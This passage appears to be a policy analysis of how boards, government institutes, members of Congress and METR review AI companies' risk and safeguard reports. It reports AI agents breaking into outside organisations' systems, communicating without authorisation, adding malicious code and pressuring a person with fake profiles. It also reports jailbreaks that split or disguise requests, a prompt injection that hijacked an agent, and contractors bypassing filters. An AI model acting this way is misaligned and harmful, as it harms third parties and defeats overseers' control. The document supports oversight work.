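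Account monitoring is especially hard to test from outside. A researcher who sends hundreds of dangerous questions and keeps the account may have escaped notice, or the company may have recognised a harmless test and let it continue. A ban would show that the company can catch one conspicuous user, but not how often it catches careful ones. Testing the product also cannot show how a company ranked the routes to a weapon, or whether it had good grounds for assuming that an attacker needs months of help. Outsiders need to read the threat model to judge those decisions.

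## Internal boards and government institutes that see more than the public

A company's employees and board members are the first to judge its threat model, and they get the full safeguard report or can ask for it. The American and British governments' AI institutes see some of the same material under voluntary agreements, and since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic's offices. These readers can answer questions that the public version leaves open, but most have no duty to tell the public what they concluded.

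### Readers inside the companies

| Reader | What it receives | Can it stop a release? | Who chooses its members | Does the public learn its view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities and safeguard reports | No, it advises management | OpenAI, from among its leaders | Through OpenAI's system cards |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Any report it asks management for | Yes | The board | Only if OpenAI or the committee publishes it |
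| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full Risk Report and staff criticism of it | Yes, they make the decision | Anthropic | Through the public version |
| Anthropic's board | The same, after those two have approved it | In one special case under the policy | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the shareholders | No duty to publish |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same as the board | In the same special case | Its own trustees | No duty to publish |
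| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Plans for models that reach an alert threshold | They can refuse to approve a plan | Google | No duty to publish |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence most closely but can't stop a launch. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers part of their agreements with the company.

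The committee may demand any report, but it still depends on staff to tell it that something is wrong, and they don't always do so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter about similar incidents at Anthropic, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that by OpenAI's own account one of its teams had noticed the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter. That failure involved monitoring models during tests, but staff could also fail to escalate news of a serious jailbreak.

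At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk Report, which covers safeguards as well as capabilities, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate. Anthropic promises to share the approved report and the staff's criticism "promptly" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to give them the safeguard report before going ahead with a release. The change gives them less chance to object before a model is released.

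Risk Reports also come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already covered. For other models, directors and trustees may not read the full argument until customers are already using the model.

The special case in the table applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its competitors. It might argue that its own model adds little to the total risk because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives them a veto when Anthropic has admitted that industry-wide risk is high, but not when it has concluded, perhaps wrongly, that its safeguards are good enough.

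Anthropic also relies on its employees to object. Until July 2026, it promised unredacted Risk Reports to everyone with ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people and gives other staff with ordinary clearance a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Most employees may therefore be unable to read some of the facts most relevant to forming an opinion. Those who receive the unredacted reports can tell the company if they think the public version leaves out too much. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, but the policy gives no employee a right to publish the omitted material.

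Google DeepMind and xAI have disclosed less about who reads their evidence. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Google hasn't said which council considered Gemini 3 Pro or what evidence it read. xAI's August 2025 framework made individual "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but it gave outsiders little information about who checks the evidence before a launch.

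### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would have a say in who runs it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the company's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

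On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Before this, the trust could read a report and question management, but it had no formal way under the policy to get a second opinion.

The trust's power to request a review is especially important for misuse, because reviews of significantly redacted reports are required only for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could give dangerous help with biology without meeting that definition. The trust could still request a review of that model's safeguards, but it may choose a private one, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result or announce that the review took place.

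The trust's other source of influence is the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove directors who hold a majority of the seats, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a weaker hold on that majority, in which the trust can choose only three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold just over half of the votes for those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove this person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

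Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

A trust that thought a model's safeguards were too weak could therefore commission a review and replace some directors, hoping the new board would overrule management. This could influence a company over several years, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise thinks the trust has only a limited ability to hold Anthropic accountable on safety.

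### What the American and British institutes receive

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. They also provided for joint research on testing models and reducing their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, works with both companies too. These arrangements are voluntary, so the companies can decide what to hand over, and neither institute can forbid a release.

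In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI each published an account of this work. Anthropic had given the testers prototypes of its classifiers and several versions of its models, ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker has to guess. They also received information about the design, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on prohibited requests, and safeguard reports. So government testers have read at least some version of the documents that the public gets in redacted form.

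With this access, the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching them. They also found that false claims about human review could mislead the system, and that attackers could hide harmful requests in code or split them into harmless-looking pieces.

OpenAI gave the British institute similar help. The institute's testers used prototypes of the safeguards and models without the usual refusals, and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response to some of these, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. CAISI concentrated on security and found two flaws in ChatGPT agent. By combining them with a prompt injection,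 its testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The access described in these accounts would let an institute answer questions the public can't. For example, OpenAI published only separate success rates for ChatGPT agent's safeguard layers. A tester who can switch safeguards on and off could run the same questions through every combination of them. The combined result would be far more informative than the separate rates, and publishing it would not reveal how to carry out an attack.

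OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts and had an interest in showing that the partnerships worked. But they also admitted that government testers had broken a safeguard badly enough to need a redesign, which makes the accounts somewhat more credible. The accounts are good evidence that the institutes find serious weaknesses and that companies repair many of them, but much weaker evidence that the repaired safeguards were adequate, because the institutes did not publish a verdict on that.

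### Who decides what the institutes publish

In 2024 the British institute wrote that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. These limits are reasonable for a body that depends on companies for access, but they mean that readers cannot expect a full report after each test.

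Much of what the public learns comes through the companies. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that its system cards report the findings of outside testers, including the two institutes, "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. Anthropic (2026) lists both institutes among its outside testers on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, but does not specify which documents they get.

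The institutes sometimes publish unwelcome findings themselves. On 4 August 2026, the British institute disclosed that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent reportedly tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The disclosure embarrassed Anthropic, so companies evidently can't keep every bad result private. But the incident had affected outsiders, and an institute might feel less obliged to publish a private doubt about a classifier.

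An institute's silence about a developer is hard to interpret. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer's published refusal to endorse the safeguards cut the reader's confidence in them from 64% to 20%. Suppose an equally accurate institute reviews half of the developers that publish favourable summaries, and publishes all its endorsements but none of its refusals. If readers don't know which developers it reviewed, the lack of an endorsement should lower their confidence only to about 54%, because most developers without one were never reviewed.

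The private refusal could still make people safer by persuading the developer to repair the safeguards before launch. But the public would hear nothing whether the developer repaired them or ignored the refusal. The institutes could reduce this doubt by publishing a list of the models they had tested and stating whether any serious weaknesses remained unfixed at release.

### What happened when members of Congress asked

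On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models ran without the standard safeguards that Anthropic applies to public use.

Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with 17 questions and asked it to publish the logs. The questions covered how Anthropic had monitored the models, whether they had the same refusal training as its public models, and how often in the past year its internal models had gone beyond their authorised environment. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 members sent a separate letter to OpenAI about its own incident.

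Anthropic replied on 24 August, the members' deadline. On 2 September, Casar called the response "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs and, by his count, had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but he still did not know which models or what period they covered, or whether it could now rule out further incidents. He also wanted to know how many times its internal models had gone beyond their authorised environment.

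In one of the disputed answers, Anthropic had assured the members that its production safeguards, the ones it uses for public models, "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. He was right that an assurance alone proves little, but the claim can be tested without publishing all the logs. Anthropic could run the recorded sessions through its production safeguards and report at what point they intervened. It could also let CAISI repeat the test in private and publish the result.

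Anthropic may have had good reason not to publish raw logs, since they could expose weaknesses in the three organisations' systems. That risk would justify redacting the logs or showing them only to selected readers, but it would not explain why the company gave no count of past incidents, because a total reveals no vulnerability.

Casar could not force Anthropic to answer, because an individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce documents. House committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees, and Casar belonged to the minority. He set a new deadline of 15 September and asked for full answers and the release of future findings. He found OpenAI's reply insufficient too and gave it the same deadline, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

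The correspondence still gave the public some information. In his second letter, Casar recounts Anthropic's admission that the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. His office also published links to both companies' replies, so anyone can compare the questions with the answers. The two institutes had much better access to the companies' safeguards than Casar, but their exchanges with the companies remain largely private.

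### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that evaluators face an uneven balance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

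Anthropic chose Faculty first, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and agreed to pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do good work, but a critical report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee.

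The companies and the evaluators also disagreed about who would control publication. Companies had controlled it before; OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks had changed by 8 October.

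Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they concluded and published. For new firms, however, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

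On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with a few exceptions such as customer data, legally privileged conversations and the architecture of the models. METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. If these terms hold in practice, they go well beyond what either government institute has promised the public.

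OpenAI took longer, and some of its staff doubted its commitment. In October, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't show who was right. But embedded evaluators rely on conversations with staff, so fear of dismissal could limit what evaluators learn even if their contract gives them generous access.

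On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of partners but argued the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator access according to the needs of its assessment, which is narrower than employee-level access.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm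 something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These terms would greatly help readers of safeguard reports, but OpenAI's first assessments focus instead on whether models act against their developers' intentions and on the protections OpenAI uses during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether OpenAI would notice a model secretly working against it. Even if Apollo found no problems, that would be little evidence about whether a determined user could get help with a biological weapon from ChatGPT.

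## Outside reviewers who read the unredacted report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's unredacted reports for more than a year before its employees moved into the company's offices. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews, which are an unusually detailed record of what an outsider can learn from an unredacted report and share publicly. The reviews cover misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and AI that automates research. None covers misuse safeguards, so readers can use them as evidence of how well outside review works but can learn almost nothing from them about whether Claude's protections against weapons misuse are sufficient.

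### How METR conducts a review

The method began as a trial in 2025, with an Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its policy. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its proposed redactions, an internal critique of it, and some of the underlying data.

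According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it had to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be. Such a checklist helps with unmarked omissions because a reviewer can ask the company to state that nothing important is missing, even if the reviewer has never heard of a particular test.

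At least one of Anthropic's answers was doubtful. The company first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to keep suspicious plans out of it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to speak to only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

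The next review followed similar steps. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, gives the dates:

1. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report with its proposed redactions.
2. METR questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. It asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.
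3. On 25 February, METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March.
4. METR updated its review, and on 4 March it gave Anthropic both versions to check before publication.

The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review and let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR accepted because the process was still a trial. But METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked what happened to the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

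### Four tests of a redaction

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions and to judge them by four tests. In March 2026, METR applied the same tests to the five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Question | METR's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
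| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Mostly, with small problems in two labels |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's interests and the public's reasonable? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. Only someone with the unredacted text could have found these small errors.

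METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It made one exception, for some information in a single passage that Anthropic could have released with little downside. METR did not identify the passage, so readers cannot press Anthropic to publish that information.

The materiality test covers only whether a redaction affects the points on which METR disagrees with the company, but a removed passage could just as easily be the reason METR agrees. METR addressed this gap in March by stating that the redacted information had not had a large influence on its conclusions overall.

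In the 2025 trial, some redactions were material. They covered how much more computation Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR relied on this information when it judged what the models could do, but still thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. Because METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of computation, the public had to trust both METR and Anthropic on that point.

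### Answers that never reached the report

Anthropic's private answers affected the March review more than the five redacted passages did. METR had a significant objection about whether the tasks used to train Claude Opus 4.6 rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that in a basic check by staff, those tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the objection to a minor one.

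METR dropped two other objections after Anthropic responded. METR had asked why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic explained the cause. METR had also suggested checking whether the model reasons openly when it decides to cheat on an impossible task, and Anthropic replied that it generally does. METR published the second answer in its review, but not the first.

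Some answers made METR more sceptical. After learning about changes in scale and training, it was less willing to assume that Opus 4.6 would behave like the previous model. Anthropic also admitted to problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

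METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put these answers in its report, so its favourable verdict on the redactions covers only five marked passages, not everything the public was missing. A reader who learns that a company's redactions are immaterial may wrongly conclude that nothing material is absent. But the review did get some information published. Anthropic's revisions between the February and March drafts led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones, and in one case Anthropic added to the report a result it had first given only in private.

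### How the five reviews differ

| Review | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over METR's text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist, one interview | Publication review; no changes | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Redaction and veto; one point reworded | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found some of the argument weak |
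| May 2026 | Automated research by models up to Opus 4.6 | Supplement on the evidence, written answers | Redaction and veto; neither used | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal Risk Report only | Redaction and veto; neither used | Questioned the method; agreed that the risk was low |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by models of 15 July | Private report, extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Agreed that the risk was low; thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

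The May review is the clearest case of an outsider finding a fault that ordinary readers could not have found. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's key question, which was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

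Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted this account and wrote that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated the mistake despite having the unredacted sabotage report, because the correct information was in neither that report nor the answers METR had received by then.

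METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the same conclusion, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. That evidence was more reassuring than the survey, but some of it could only become available after Anthropic released the model.

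The February report had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Counting redactions is a poor way to measure secrecy because a company can avoid redactions by writing a summary instead.

The review of 20 October was much lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report of August 2026 and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later gave its embedded evaluators. They made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up the outcome as METR questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

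METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, and its disagreement was more serious. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews for a companion study, in which it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

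The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), would score very differently from the March report on the four tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing and that it matters, but they cannot reproduce METR's reasoning.

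In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one for withholding the more detailed estimates of the speed-up, which NDTV says METR also had trouble communicating because of the redactions. The argument would rarely apply to misuse safeguards, since the number of jailbreaks that testers found would not help a rival build a more capable model.

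### No METR review of chemical and biological safeguards

METR said in a footnote to its May review that it had not examined the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It has since reviewed two sections of the August report, but not the one on those weapons. That section disclosed an 11-month gap in the classifiers' coverage, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered the most serious disclosure in the document. METR's *Updates* page, which lists publications through 5 November 2026, includes no review of a chemical or biological section.

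METR has not published a review of Anthropic's case that its misuse safeguards are sufficient, although the company first wrote safeguard reports to support that case. The nearest equivalent is the work of the American and British institutes, which read safeguard reports and attacked the classifiers but did not publish a judgment on whether the safeguards were adequate.

METR may not be the right organisation to fill the gap, because it says it lacks expertise in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has that expertise, but it advised Anthropic on the threat model in 2025, so it would partly be judging an argument it had helped to shape. A reviewer would also have less outside evidence to rely on. Months of public use reassured METR about automated research, which would be hard to hide if it worked. Someone using a model to plan a biological attack would have strong reason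 to hide it, so months without a known incident would be much less reassuring.

METR's method could still work for a qualified reviewer. The reviewer could use a checklist to record whether the classifiers' training data included any of the attacks used to test them, and whether the company had set a limit in advance for how often jailbreaks may be available. The reviewer could publish either answer without helping an attacker. A third question, whether the classifiers cover all traffic, would need more care. If they don't, the reviewer should publish that only after the company has closed the gap.

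### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR to do this work. According to NDTV, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but the companies it works with give it access to their models and tokens, the credit needed to run them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Unlike Faculty, METR does not rely on company fees for income, but its work depends on companies continuing to give it access.

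Critics have also questioned where the donations come from. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR. Protos had not evaluated whether this was true. Moskovitz said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. If a major donor had a stake in Anthropic, METR should disclose it, as *Audit Cards* recommends for any evaluator. Such a stake would not show that the reviews were biased, and METR published both its May criticism and its November disagreement about the threshold.

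For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies decide which of their secrets it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on the whole industry. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

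The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information. The public knows that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and withdrew after an unfavourable private report. This is worse for readers than the veto in the March review, because METR could tell the public that that review was under way.

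METR stands by its conclusions but admitted that the need for good relationships with companies had influenced its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

A little leniency can make an endorsement noticeably less informative. In the earlier invented example, an independent reviewer's endorsement raised a reader's confidence in a developer's safeguards from 64% to 84%. If the reviewer turned a quarter of its refusals into endorsements to keep companies' goodwill, regardless of the safeguards' quality, an endorsement would raise confidence to only 78%. METR describes softening minor claims, not verdicts, so the effect on its reviews is probably smaller. Readers can allow for this softening only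 because METR disclosed it.

### Anthropic's rules and a proposal for audits

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for a "significantly redacted" report on a "highly capable" model. Beyond that, the company committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

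METR's experience shows two weaknesses in the compulsory rule. First, Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, and the November review shows that an informed outsider can disagree with the company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. Second, the rule depends on redactions. The February report had no redactions for METR to assess, but METR still found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. A report on biological misuse could have the same problem.

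The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much a review can establish. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If a review's level were published, readers would know whether the auditor had spent three weeks with a document or had been able to check the company's records independently.

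METR's reviews of the sabotage reports are closer to the lower end of this scale, because a small team examined one document at a time and relied heavily on the company's answers. METR requested staff interviews in 2025 as an early attempt at a stronger review. An employee who had not seen the official answers could have contradicted them, but one interview gave METR little chance of catching a false answer.

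## What the August 2026 Risk Report revealed about earlier reports

An employee can also give a reviewer a false answer in good faith. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered traffic from tens of thousands of contractors for 11 months, and that it had overlooked this traffic when it wrote its previous Risk Report. The disclosure appeared deep in a 186-page document covering events up to 15 July, and most news coverage led with other topics. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on an unreleased model and on Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment.

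### The contractors' traffic

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results to train and test the models. Anthropic gets many of these contractors through outside vendors. Between May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers, and April 2026, those classifiers did not check any of the exchanges on the human-feedback platforms these contractors use. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just rate fixed answers.

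The cause was a flag, a label attached to traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking on these platforms and also switched off logging, so the staff who review alerts would not have seen any dangerous requests from contractors. The absence of alerts therefore could not show whether contractors had made such requests.

The vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

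In a second incident on the same platforms, some contractors did go beyond their assigned work. In April 2026, after a tip from outside the company, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the model's weights or customer data. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it unlikely that anyone had used this access for biological weapons. He was more worried that they had used the model's answers to train a rival model.

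### What the search of old transcripts found

Without alerts to review, Anthropic had to search the transcripts. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the 11 months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

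Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The search is good evidence that contractors did not openly ask for help with weapons in large numbers, because some such requests would almost certainly have been among the 62. It is weaker evidence about anyone who tried to hide what they were doing.

The red-teaming transcripts are the main weakness. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job, so an attacker in that job would have looked like any other red-teamer. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. Even if none of those 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could be, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest task for a company of Anthropic's size.

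The search also covered only the human side of each conversation, so it could have missed a well-disguised question even if the answer was plainly dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes it as a search of retained transcripts, so it could not have covered any that the company had not kept. The reliability of the result depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. Anthropic could estimate this rate by mixing known harmful examples into the transcripts and counting how many the model finds.

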